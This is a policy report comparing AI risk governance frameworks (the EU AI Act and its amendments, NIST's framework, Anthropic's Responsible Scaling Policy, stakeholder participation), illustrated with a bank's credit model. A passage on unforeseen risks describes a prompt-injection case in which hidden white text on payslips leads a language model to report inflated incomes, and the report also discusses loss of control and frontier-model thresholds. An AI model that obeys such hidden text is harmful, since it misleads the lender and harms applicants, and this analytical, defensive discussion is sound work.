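Unlike the NIST and ISO documents, the EU AI Act is binding law. It bans a few practices outright and sets common duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Two lists determine which systems are high-risk. The first covers AI used as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The second covers uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring. The duties apply from December 2027 for uses on the second list and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Some other systems, such as chatbots, have only transparency duties.

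The lists specialise the law by selecting who must comply but do little to tailor the duties. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy from both a credit model and a system that marks exams, but does not specify that level for either. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to supply such details. Once the EU has adopted a standard, a company that follows it will be legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no such presumption.

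Lists are easier to apply than case-by-case judgements of risk, but can misclassify a particular system. The bank's credit model would remain high-risk in law even if tests found almost no errors. A harmful use that lawmakers had not thought of might also be missing from the list. This is one reason *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* separates legal judgements of risk from those based on measurement.

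General-purpose models do not fit a list of uses, because their developers cannot know everything customers will do with them. The Act has had separate rules for these models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, with some exceptions for open-source ones, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

### From a principle to an instruction

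The requirement to measure whether a system makes more errors for some groups than for others illustrates how general wording becomes more specific. NIST's framework starts with the principle that AI should be fair and its harmful biases managed. Under its *Measure* function, organisations then choose measures, starting with the most significant risks, and document anything they will not or cannot measure.

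In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) propose 42 controls that each address several risks and laws at once. They work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. One control is to set up and apply a framework for testing fairness, which a company then adapts to each law. New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools, for example, requires a specific calculation.

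| Step | Rule | What becomes clearer | What is lost or still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST principle | AI should be fair, with harmful bias managed | The goal, for every system | What to measure |
| NIST outcome | Measure the most significant risks first; document what remains unmeasured | The order of work and the need to record gaps | Two banks may choose measures that nobody can compare |
| Unified control | Set up and apply fairness testing | A task that a manager can assign and an auditor can check | A weak test could satisfy the wording |
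| Local Law 144 | Compare how often the tool selects people from each group | The calculation, so two auditors with the same data should agree | Other uses, and errors that selection rates do not reveal |
| The bank's own rule | At most 3% wrongful refusals in any group, judged by the upper limit | What the bank must do with the result | Other lenders may set a different limit |

The hiring law's measure would mislead the bank. Auditors divide the selection rate for each group by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. Suppose 80% of the applicants in each of the bank's groups would repay, and the model correctly refuses everyone else. It would approve 78.4% of the larger group and 76% of the smaller one:

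76% ÷ 78.4% = 0.97

The model wrongly refuses creditworthy people in the smaller group two and a half times as often as those in the larger one. Its ratio of 0.97 would still raise no concern under a common rule of thumb in US employment law, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

Selection rates still have an advantage for employers, who seldom know how well the people they rejected would have done, because the measure does not require that information. The bank has the same gap in its data on past refusals, so a good instruction for lenders might require both measures. A hospital would need a different measure, such as how often a diagnostic tool misses a disease in each group. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also points out that a fairness measure suitable for hiring may not suit a clinic.

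Specific rules are therefore worth having only if someone who knows the sector writes them. It also helps to record which principle each test serves. If the bank's records show only a ratio of 0.97, an auditor can confirm the arithmetic but may not notice that the bank has measured the wrong thing.

### How widely organisations use these frameworks

In 2025, Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, excluding China, about which rules had influenced their organisations' decisions on responsible AI.

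| Law or framework | Share reporting an influence |
|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | 60% |
| EU AI Act | 43% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 36% |
| NIST framework | 33% |

These figures measure influence, which could mean anything from reading a summary to obtaining a certificate. Estimates of actual practice vary widely. In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said their organisations had no responsible AI policies. But ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 professionals and found AI policies in 38% of organisations. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, and a "policy" can be a single page or a detailed set of procedures.

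In a survey of 525 US professionals in Schellman's *New Report* (2026), 74% considered their organisations ready for an AI audit, but Schellman judged that only 27% were. Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it benefits if companies think they are unprepared. Overconfidence is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on Schellman's standard of readiness.

None of these surveys shows whether a framework reduces harm. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined that question indirectly by simulating staff at a consumer lender. They gave a language model the NIST framework and one of four roles, from senior executive to the person in charge of a system. It then had to respond to a poorly justified refusal, an apparent disparity between groups, or staff who relied too heavily on the system. The system was either a credit-scoring model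 or an AI assistant for loan officers. A language model scored the 120 answers, five for each combination of role, system and problem.

All 120 answers turned the framework into suitable tasks for the role, but only 57 fully met the standard for improving how the organisation governed the system, and only 22 also offered a convincing way to reduce risk. The two executive roles met the governance standard in 48 of 60 answers, compared with 9 of 60 for middle managers and people in charge of systems. The lower-ranking roles proposed useful checks but often failed to connect them to anyone with the power to act.

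The type of system mattered too. Answers about the scoring model met the standard for reducing risk in 17 of 60 cases, compared with 5 of 60 for the assistant. A scoring model has obvious things to control, such as its scores, cut-offs and error rates. An assistant can influence which facts a loan officer notices and how they justify a decision, so the risk depends more on how people work with it.

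Simulated staff are weak evidence about real ones, especially when a language model also does the scoring. Simons and Broniatowski think their simulated staff knew their organisation unusually well, so real employees might do worse. The experiment is more useful for finding gaps in a framework's guidance. It suggests that an addition for AI assistants should cover daily work and supervision as well as the model's output.

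### Overlap and cost

If frameworks have largely the same requirements, a company can do the work once and use the evidence several times. Butt and colleagues tested this for AI in transport, where vehicle makers, roadside operators and cloud companies each hold part of the evidence. They extracted 154 obligations from ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and the NIST framework and merged them into 12 controls. For systems spanning all three kinds of organisation, this reduced the number of documents by 45.9%, and 80% of the remaining documents served all three frameworks. Across four types of deployment, the reduction ranged from 25% to 50%.

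A software tool calculated these savings from the researchers' own list of the documents that separate compliance would require. No company has tested them yet. The overlap is probably real, but each control represents about 13 obligations on average, so a company still has to check their original wording.

A merged list must also keep up with changes in the law. Eisenberg and colleagues checked their controls against Colorado's AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) points out that a control can match the right law perfectly even if nobody carries it out.

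Evidence on the cost of compliance is limited. In 2021, the European Commission estimated that the draft AI Act would add about €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system worth €170,000. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. A company with 20 high-risk systems could spread that cost at roughly €10,000 to €17,000 per system, while a start-up with one product would bear the whole amount. These were forecasts for a draft, and nobody can yet compare them with actual costs because the duties for high-risk systems will apply only from December 2027 and August 2028.

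Stanford HAI provides more recent figures on planned spending, though these cover responsible AI in general. Most companies with revenue below $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million, while 22% of those with at least $30 billion budgeted $50 million or more. Small companies can still spend a larger share of their revenue. For example, $2 million is 0.4% of revenue for a $500 million company, while $50 million is 0.17% for a $30 billion company. Respondents most often named a lack of knowledge and training as an obstacle (59%), ahead of limited resources (48%) and uncertainty about regulation (41%). Clear instructions and ready-made tests may therefore help small companies more than shorter principles would.

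### One horizontal standard or many sector regulators

A horizontal standard applies the same rules across all sectors. It suits suppliers who sell similar software to banks, landlords and employers, because they can document their training data once. It also covers uses that no existing regulator supervises, and gives people the same basic protection wherever they encounter an AI system. Without a horizontal standard, rules can multiply quickly. Stanford HAI reports that US states passed a record number of AI-related bills even as federal policy shifted towards deregulation.

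Supporters of sector regulators reply that harm depends mainly on how AI is used. A banking supervisor already knows how lenders assess applicants, and a medical regulator knows how a missed diagnosis can harm a patient. They also have inspectors, legal powers and relationships with the companies they supervise. A new AI regulator would have to acquire all this, and companies could face conflicting demands from two authorities. In 2023 the UK government chose this approach and gave its existing regulators five common principles to apply in their own fields.

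Regulation by sector works less well when a regulator lacks AI expertise or when a problem crosses sectors. If a supplier's flawed income data affected loans, rental applications and insurance, three regulators might each see a small problem and miss the common cause. An authority covering all sectors could see the pattern but might struggle to judge what error rate is tolerable in mortgage decisions.

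General rules should probably set common definitions, documentation and incident reporting, while sector regulators choose the tests and limits. A bank would describe its model in the same format as a hospital, but the banking or consumer authority would decide which loan refusals count as errors. Uses without a regulator would need a default authority. Lawmakers should also say which rule prevails in a conflict, because otherwise companies will tend to follow the easier one.

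### When frontier models need their own framework

Some risks from frontier models arise before anyone uses the models for a particular purpose. Someone could steal a model from its developer, or a model could cause harm while only the developer's staff were using it. No banking or medical regulator would be able to notice. These risks justify a purpose-built framework, particularly when the possible harm is catastrophic and only the developer can run the necessary tests and put safeguards in place.

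General frameworks also give too little guidance on these models. Murray and colleagues wanted NIST's generative AI profile to give more prominence to limits on acceptable risk and to the capability levels at which a developer would pause. They also asked for a safety policy on catastrophic risks, and for the profile to cover loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The final profile does not list loss of control separately among its 12 risk areas. A framework for every user of generative AI would struggle to cover these matters in depth without burdening companies that only want a customer service chatbot.

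This is also a reason to keep a frontier framework narrow. The bank should not have to assess whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon just because its staff use the model to draft letters. The developer should make that assessment once for all its customers. Developers can rely on general frameworks for risk owners, internal audit and incident reporting.

Other risks need work from both developers and deployers. A developer cannot establish that a general-purpose model is fair in every use, because a model that summarises loan files without obvious bias might still perform worse on medical records from some groups. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that developers disclose information about the model and its supply chain, and evaluate the model under different designs and inputs. Deployers can then use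 the results to decide what to test and change in their own setting.

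## Extendability: how frameworks take in new risks

Rules that suit today's AI systems may not suit the next ones. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, about a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal covered the concerns of the time, such as emotion recognition, but had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers had to add such rules before adopting the Act in 2024.

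In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) warn that such laws may still struggle with the longer-term effects of generative AI. They expect rules about general processes, such as assessing and disclosing risks, to last longer than rules about a particular technology. They think detailed requirements suit well-understood problems, such as labelling political advertisements, and would put most of those requirements in voluntary standards, which are easier to update than laws. Their advice draws on professional experience, mostly at Google, and not on a comparison of how long different rules lasted.

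### Known gaps and unforeseen risks

A known gap is a question that somebody has raised but that remains unanswered, such as whether the people the bank turned away would have repaid. An unforeseen risk has no entry, owner or test, because nobody has thought of it.

Suppose the supplier of the bank's payslip reader replaces it with a language model. Some applicants discover that a line of white text on the payslip, invisible to loan officers, can make the model report a higher income. The bank's tests on old applications would not reveal this, because nobody had a reason to hide such text in them. Security researchers already know this trick as prompt injection, and the bank could have learned about it from a risk taxonomy or another lender's incident report.

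The bank cannot look up a risk that nobody has identified. It can still watch for changes it cannot explain, such as a sudden rise in reported incomes, and keep its old procedure ready in case it has to switch the model off.

### Ways to build in change

Frameworks use several mechanisms to take in new risks, often in combination.

| Mechanism | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Someone re-examines the framework at fixed intervals | A new risk may have to wait for the next review |
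| Event trigger | An incident, a new capability or a new use starts a revision | Someone has to notice the event and agree that it counts |
| Amendable annex | An authority can change an attached list without reopening the main text | The authority can change only what the main text permits |
| Placeholder category | The framework has a place for "other" risks | Users can easily leave it blank |
| Planned adaptive regulation | A regulator issues a rule with a plan for gathering evidence and revising it | Research takes time and money, and people may dispute the results |

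The EU Code of Practice includes a placeholder for risks it does not name. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other serious risks from their models. A placeholder works best if users have to explain why they left it blank. A bank's risk team, for example, could record each quarter what it examined, what surprised it and, if it added nothing to the risk register, why.

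In planned adaptive regulation, unlike in an ordinary review, the regulator arranges in advance to collect the evidence that a revision will need. In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few examples of this in American health, safety and environmental regulation. One was the limit on fine particles in the air. US law requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air-quality limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

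When the EPA first limited fine particles in 1997, industry groups disputed the health studies behind the rule. Congress funded more research. An institute funded by both the EPA and carmakers reanalysed the original data and largely confirmed the findings. The EPA lowered the daily limit from 65 to 35 micrograms per cubic metre in 2006. It cut the annual limit from 15 to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

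The process was slow, because the EPA has often missed its five-year deadline, and the results were not permanent. In November 2025 the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit. AI regulators would need a much shorter cycle, because developers may replace a model several times in five years.

The bank's experiment in lending to a random sample is a small example of planned adaptation, because the committee decided in advance which results would lead it to suspend the model.

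### The White House and the NIST framework

NIST calls its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) a "living document" and says it will review the framework's content and usefulness regularly. It also promises a formal review with the AI community by 2028. NIST prepared the first version through a request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

The current revision, by contrast, stems from the AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, in which the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The White House presented this as a way to protect free speech but gave no evidence in the plan that these subjects had stopped being risks.

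NIST (2026) still listed the revision among its tasks in a March presentation, and NIST's page describes the revised version as in progress. Version 1.0 therefore remains current more than 16 months after the instruction, and the several websites that have announced a published version 2.0 are wrong.

Protection has therefore not changed yet. It could weaken once NIST publishes the revision, depending on what else NIST removes. Version 1.0 tells organisations to prioritise workforce diversity and inclusion when they manage AI risks, and it separately lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, as a feature of trustworthy AI. The instruction does not mention bias, so NIST could delete the first passage and keep the second. If it deleted both, the bank would still have to obey lending discrimination law, but a lender that used the framework as a checklist might no longer think to compare error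 rates between groups.

Supporters of the instruction reasonably argue that people disagree about what "misinformation" covers, and that government guidance against it could encourage companies to suppress lawful speech. An elected government is also entitled to set an agency's priorities. But NIST could have examined the concern about misinformation in an ordinary review and perhaps narrowed the term. The White House instead chose the deletions before any consultation, and a later administration could reverse them in the same way. Companies would then have less reason to build their procedures on the framework.

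### Anthropic's changing thresholds

A company can revise its own framework much faster. Anthropic published five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic lists the recent changes, which cover two thresholds, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and governance and review. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains them.

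| Subject | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research | Anthropic must observe or expect AI progress at double the earlier rate, not just a doubling of researchers' productivity or a pace that AI has kept from slowing | Threshold is harder to cross |
| Novel weapons | The threshold covers models that can substitute for scarce experts in chemical or biological weapons | Threshold is probably harder to cross |
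| Dates covered | A report may leave out developments from the last 30 days before publication | Readers may get older information |
| Public redactions | Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists | Outsiders learn where the gaps are |
| Unredacted reports | At least 200 employees must receive them, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Fewer insiders may see all the evidence |
| Outside review | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review and approves the reviewers, who may each examine different sections | Oversight is more independent, but perhaps no reviewer sees the whole report |

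The first change is the most technical. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. Further gains have become harder, so without AI's help the rate would have fallen to 5 points. With that help it is still 10, double what it would otherwise have been. Under version 3.4, the company has still not crossed the threshold, because progress is no faster than before.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which progress keeps accelerating. If other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the pace may stay constant. This is a fair point about the present pace, but the margin could disappear quickly. If the company bought enough computing power to remove the slowdown, AI's contribution might raise the rate from 10 points to 20. A threshold that counted AI's contribution would have given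 an earlier warning.

The definition also affects when Anthropic must obtain a full outside review. This is required when a report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. Making that threshold harder to cross therefore delays mandatory review. The Trust can request a review earlier, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that it did not do so for the August report. Mowshowitz considers the new wording on automated research acceptable but worries that the weapons threshold no longer covers routes that do not depend on replacing scarce experts.

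#### Earlier versions

The policy's history since 2023 is similarly mixed. In October 2024, Anthropic added its first threshold for models that significantly advance AI development. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because these might miss emerging risks. Instead, it required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. These revisions extended the policy to risks that the first version covered poorly or not at all.

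Other changes reduced what Anthropic had to do. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed four lapses under its first policy, including a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline. The new version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued that the short deadline had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly. This is plausible, but the company also relaxed the rule after failing to meet it.

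Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on May 14, 2025, excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the company's next security standard had to withstand. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company argued that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get around a model's filters than to steal the model, and that few employees could steal it anyway. The argument may be correct, but outsiders had almost no opportunity to test it before the release.

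Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unconditional commitment to keep risk acceptable, and GovAI describes it as the most significant update so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that the new version broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. The change gave Anthropic flexibility, but it means people outside the company can no longer hold it to that commitment.

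The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice. It records the differences in the changelog but does not have to publish evidence that a new threshold works better than the old one.

### Amending the EU's list of high-risk uses

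The EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in an annex that the European Commission can amend. The Commission can add a use that falls within one of the annex's eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must consider evidence such as how widely the AI is used, past harm, how far people depend on the output and whether they can reverse its effects. It also consults experts from the member states. An addition takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months, a period they can extend by another three months.

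The Commission could probably add tenant-screening software to the list, for example, because one of the eight areas is access to essential services. If AI companions harmed lonely users, however, that use might not fit any of the areas. Parliament and the Council would then have to change the law itself, as they would to ban a practice. The Commission must review the list and the bans every year, which should help it notice such gaps.

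Removing a use is harder. The Commission has to show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law. Good test results from one bank would not be enough to remove credit scoring, because other lenders' models might still be harmful.

These limits do not bind the legislators, who changed the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, mainly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and some countries had not set up their supervisory authorities. The Commission published a working document with its analysis but no full impact assessment.

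*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that from December 2, 2026, the amended Act bans AI "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban followed a scandal at the start of 2026, when users of xAI's Grok chatbot produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Lawmakers took less than a year to respond to a harm that the original list of bans had not covered.

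The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for the uses in the annex now apply from December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the first duties were due. Companies had known for months that a delay was likely, but those that prepared on time had spent money their slower competitors could save.

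Protection therefore increased for people in fake images and decreased, at least temporarily, for people assessed by high-risk systems. Without a review, the gap between the bank's two groups leads to about 30 additional wrongful refusals a month in the smaller group. If a similar bank waited for the Act's duties before acting, there would be about 480 additional wrongful refusals over the 16 months. Other laws against discrimination might prompt it to act sooner.

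The delay is defensible for technical duties, because companies would have struggled to meet them without the standards that explain them. But lawmakers could have kept the original date for simpler duties that don't depend on a detailed standard, such as assigning competent people to oversee a system.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after the standards and other support were ready, with 2027 and 2028 as final deadlines. Parliament and the Council made those deadlines the fixed starting dates. Companies can plan more easily around fixed dates, but lawmakers may face pressure for another postponement if the standards are late again.

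### Is a framework that is easy to extend also easy to weaken?

The main objection to extendable frameworks is that people can use the same flexibility to remove protections. A company often discovers how expensive a threshold is just as a new model approaches it, which gives the company's managers a strong motive to find fault with the threshold. The people whom the threshold protects may not know that anyone is considering a change.

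The three cases support this objection, but a rigid framework has problems of its own. Without a way to amend the Act, the EU could not have added its ban on nudification apps. Old tests can also use up time that staff need for new risks. Mowshowitz adds that if nobody could loosen a rule, people would avoid making strict ones. He would still require much stronger grounds for a change than companies do now, particularly when it affects a pending decision. He would also have companies accept some real disadvantages to keep a commitment they have come to think is mistaken.

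Published reasons are a modest safeguard. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of the company's former safety goals. One was to become, by January 2027, at least as good as the outside hackers in its bug bounty programme at finding ways past its weapons filters. Anthropic recorded the goal as complete on October 6 and removed it on October 19. Readers can compare the promise with the result, which they could not do if the company had replaced the page.

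Reasons for a change are less useful when they appear on the day it takes effect. Several changes can also make a policy much weaker even if each seems sensible by itself. To address this, a developer could assess its models against both the old and new thresholds in its next risk report. If a model crossed only the old threshold, readers would know that the revision had affected the outcome.

Outside reviewers could also test the reasons for a change. METR reviewed whether Anthropic's models had crossed the automated research threshold, but the company's policy doesn't require a similar review when the threshold itself changes. A reviewer who saw the proposed wording before it took effect could check whether it would have changed any past decision, and in which direction.

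The EU's rules for its annex make loosening harder than tightening. Anthropic could do something similar by requiring the Trust's approval, not just its advice, for any change that makes a threshold harder to cross. Some changes are hard to classify, and a company may call a looser rule a clarification. The reviewer's check on past decisions would also help with these cases.

No such rule can bind an authority that can replace it. The White House can instruct NIST regardless of any review commitments in the framework, and EU legislators can postpone duties that the Commission has no power to postpone. Stricter procedures may still discourage casual changes and give opponents time to respond. In a democracy, the legislature should keep the power to change the rules, but it can publish an assessment of who would lose protection before it votes.

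The bank can apply the same principle on a small scale. Its risk committee could lower the 3% tolerance at once but require an independent review and 60 days' notice to raise it. An increase would not apply to models already awaiting a decision. Even a rise to 3.5% would permit up to 40 more wrongful refusals a month, 35 in the larger group and 5 in the smaller one. The notice period would give the directors time to ask why the bank needed the increase.

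## Representation: whose knowledge and concerns count

The notice period would let the bank's directors question a higher tolerance, but the applicants affected by the extra errors would have no say. The requirement of representation, which Hohma and colleagues derived from the Munich workshops, addresses this gap. It is that different stakeholders give input. A stakeholder is a person or group that influences a risk decision or is affected by it. The bank's stakeholders include its loan officers, its supplier, the regulator and loan applicants.

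### Why involve them

Stakeholders often know things experts miss. For example, a rejected applicant might know that the refusal appeared in a credit file and made the next lender wary. One error by the bank's model would then lead to further refusals by other lenders, which the bank's estimate of 50 wrongful refusals a month in the smaller group does not include.

People also deserve a say in risks that others impose on them, even if they have nothing new to tell the experts. The bank's 3% tolerance is a judgement about how much harm applicants should bear, partly for the bank's benefit.

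Finally, people may accept a decision more readily if they helped to make it. IRGC gives the example of companies that planned to test hydraulic fracturing for gas in Germany but underestimated the importance of involving local communities. The communities mobilised against the projects between 2014 and 2016, and the companies cancelled their plans.

These reasons call for different kinds of participation. If the bank only wants knowledge, a dozen well-chosen interviews may be enough. If applicants have a right to a say, they need some influence over the result, and it matters who speaks for them. Acceptance is a poor reason on its own, because a company can also gain it for a harmful system through good publicity.

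### Concern assessment and the escalator

In IRGC's concern assessment, researchers use surveys, interviews and other social science methods to study people's fears and values, how different groups are likely to react, and whether those groups think the benefits and risks are fairly shared. Renn argues that this is necessary because people decide what counts as a risk, and one person's risk may be another's opportunity.

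A concern assessment at the bank might find that applicants accept an occasional mistake but resent having no quick way to correct it, which the error rate would not show. But people can also misjudge probabilities. IRGC notes that they tend to overestimate how likely events are when those events come easily to mind, such as those in the news. The bank should therefore rely on applicants to say what matters to them, but still measure how often the model makes mistakes.

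IRGC proposes an "escalator" of participation, in which the kind of risk determines which groups take part and each step adds a group to those already involved.

| Risk | Who joins | Their task | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Regulators and industry experts | Apply existing routines | How often the payslip reader makes mistakes |
| Complex | Outside scientists | Improve knowledge of the risk and the options | Which variables cause the gap in refusals |
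| Uncertain | Affected stakeholders | Decide together on the best way forward | Whether to lend to a random sample of people the bank would normally refuse |
| Ambiguous | Civil society | Debate the risk and its wider implications | Which measure of fairness to use |

The escalator saves effort on minor risks, but it is partly circular. The bank may not discover that people disagree about fairness until it asks them, and if it has already classified the risk as complex, it will ask only scientists. IRGC partly avoids this by involving stakeholders in the pre-assessment, before anyone classifies the risk.

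The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, starts from the possible harm instead. *Reality Check* (2025) describes the institute's workbook, in which a project team first identifies the groups a system is most likely to harm, then involves them in proportion to the risks. This is probably a better default for the bank, since even a simple, well-understood error can lead it to refuse someone a loan.

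### Methods of participation

The methods differ in how much influence they give people and what decision-makers receive at the end.

| Method | How it works | What it produces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Anyone may comment on a proposal | Written objections and suggestions | Mostly insiders respond |
| User panel | The same people meet regularly | Reports of problems in daily use | It may omit people the system turned away |
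| Citizens' assembly | Randomly selected people hear experts and deliberate | Reasoned recommendations | It is expensive, and officials can ignore it |
| Worker representation | Unions or works councils negotiate with the employer | Agreements on how staff use a system | It does not cover customers |
| Participatory red-teaming | People from outside the company try to make a system fail | Examples of failures | It does not show how common they are |
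| Impact assessment | The organisation studies possible harms, ideally with those affected | A record of harms and safeguards | The organisation assesses itself |

Online tools can make consultation more informative. *AI-Voyager* (2026) describes Polis, which Taiwan has used in lawmaking. People vote on one another's statements, and the software groups those who vote alike. It then shows which statements have support across the groups, so officials can see more than which side submitted the most comments.

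Assemblies reach people who would never answer a consultation. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI. Such a group can weigh competing values, but it would be poorly suited to finding faults in a particular model, which red-teaming does better. At a hacking conference in Las Vegas in 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make chatbots from several companies misbehave.

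Workers have the strongest rights in some countries. German employers need the works council's agreement to use technology that can monitor employees' performance, which could include software that records how often each loan officer reverses a refusal. The EU AI Act gives workers less power. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

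### Who takes part in AI development

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official guidance with what companies do. They analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations outside the private sector, surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. The organisations' most common reasons for participation were to shift decision-making power towards affected people and to understand the setting in which those people would encounter the system. Each reason appeared in guidance from 26 of the 29 organisations.

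Practitioners mostly involved stakeholders who mattered commercially. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% chose understanding stakeholders' needs, and only 11% chose giving a say to the people affected.

| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| General public | 28% | 4% |

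Practitioners who expected their system to affect one of these groups were not significantly more likely to involve that group. Rejected loan applicants belong to the first group because loan officers, not applicants, use the model.

Participation also tended to come late. The most common methods were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), both of which took place after the main decisions had been made. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objectives with users or other affected people. Nearly half said it was hard to get colleagues to act on what stakeholders had told them. One reported a serious risk to a vulnerable group, but the managers cared only about possible damage to the company's reputation.

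The respondents were mostly men based in the UK. The recruitment material mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it may have attracted people who cared about the subject, and a more typical sample might report even less participation.

### Does participation change decisions?

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined whether public comments influenced AI policy in three countries. They classified every respondent, checked how each government had publicised its consultation, and compared the comments with what each government published afterwards.

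| Country and subject | Submissions | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI (2023) | 510 | The government published a response and linked some comments to measures such as a temporary expert group |
| Colombia, AI roadmap (2024) | 73 | The final version appeared six days after comments closed, with the same structure and content |
| United States, open-weight models (2024) | 326 | The final report mentioned the consultation but did not show how comments had influenced it |

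The United States received about one submission per million people. Colombia gave the public just over a week to respond, and 57.5% of its respondents were academics. Aaronson and Moreno concluded that all three governments had informed and consulted the public, but that none had changed its policies in response.

This verdict seems too harsh on Australia, given the expert group. Comparing documents also cannot prove that comments had no effect, since officials may change their minds without saying so. But the public cannot see this kind of influence. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32% of people thought their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

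Participation can have more effect when people help to design the system. *The Right to AI* (2025) reviews nine projects, including WeBuildAI, in which people connected with a food charity helped design an algorithm for distributing donations. Each participant built a model of their own preferences, and the algorithm combined the models by a vote. In a test on past data, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the charity's staff had.

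Reports of such successes need checking. *The Right to AI* describes another project in which patients and clinicians helped design medical AI, and credits it with reducing diagnostic bias. *The urban right to AI* (2026) cites the same original study but reports only that the project identified risks of bias and improved accountability. The difference matters because finding a bias helps patients only if someone then corrects it.

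### Fundamental rights impact assessments in the EU

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. AI in critical infrastructure is exempt. The bank would have to carry out an assessment, but only from December 2027. The Act's duties for high-risk systems in regulated products start in August 2028.

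The text on the European Commission's *Article 27* page lists what the assessment must contain:

- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the supervisory authority and updates the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases, it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the provider has already done.

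The article does not require deployers to consult the people affected, though the preamble encourages it. According to the European Commission's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", such as representatives of affected groups, where appropriate. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed requiring larger deployers to involve such representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for responses, but this requirement was dropped during negotiations.

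The bank could therefore comply by having its own staff list the smaller group and guess what its members fear. EU data protection law goes slightly further by requiring an organisation that carries out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate". DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, which combines the two assessments, has a section for these views in the data protection part.

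The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by the campaign group EDRi reports that the fundamental rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but that deployers may refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating material. This saves work, but EDRi fears it could become a shortcut. A bank that looked only at privacy, for example, could miss unfair refusals.

The Commission can still encourage participation through the official questionnaire, which deployers will have to use once it is final. It has invited comments on the draft until January 15, 2027, and asked deployers to test it (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). The final version should ask whom the deployer consulted, what those people said and what changed as a result, so that a deployer that consulted nobody would have to tell the authority.

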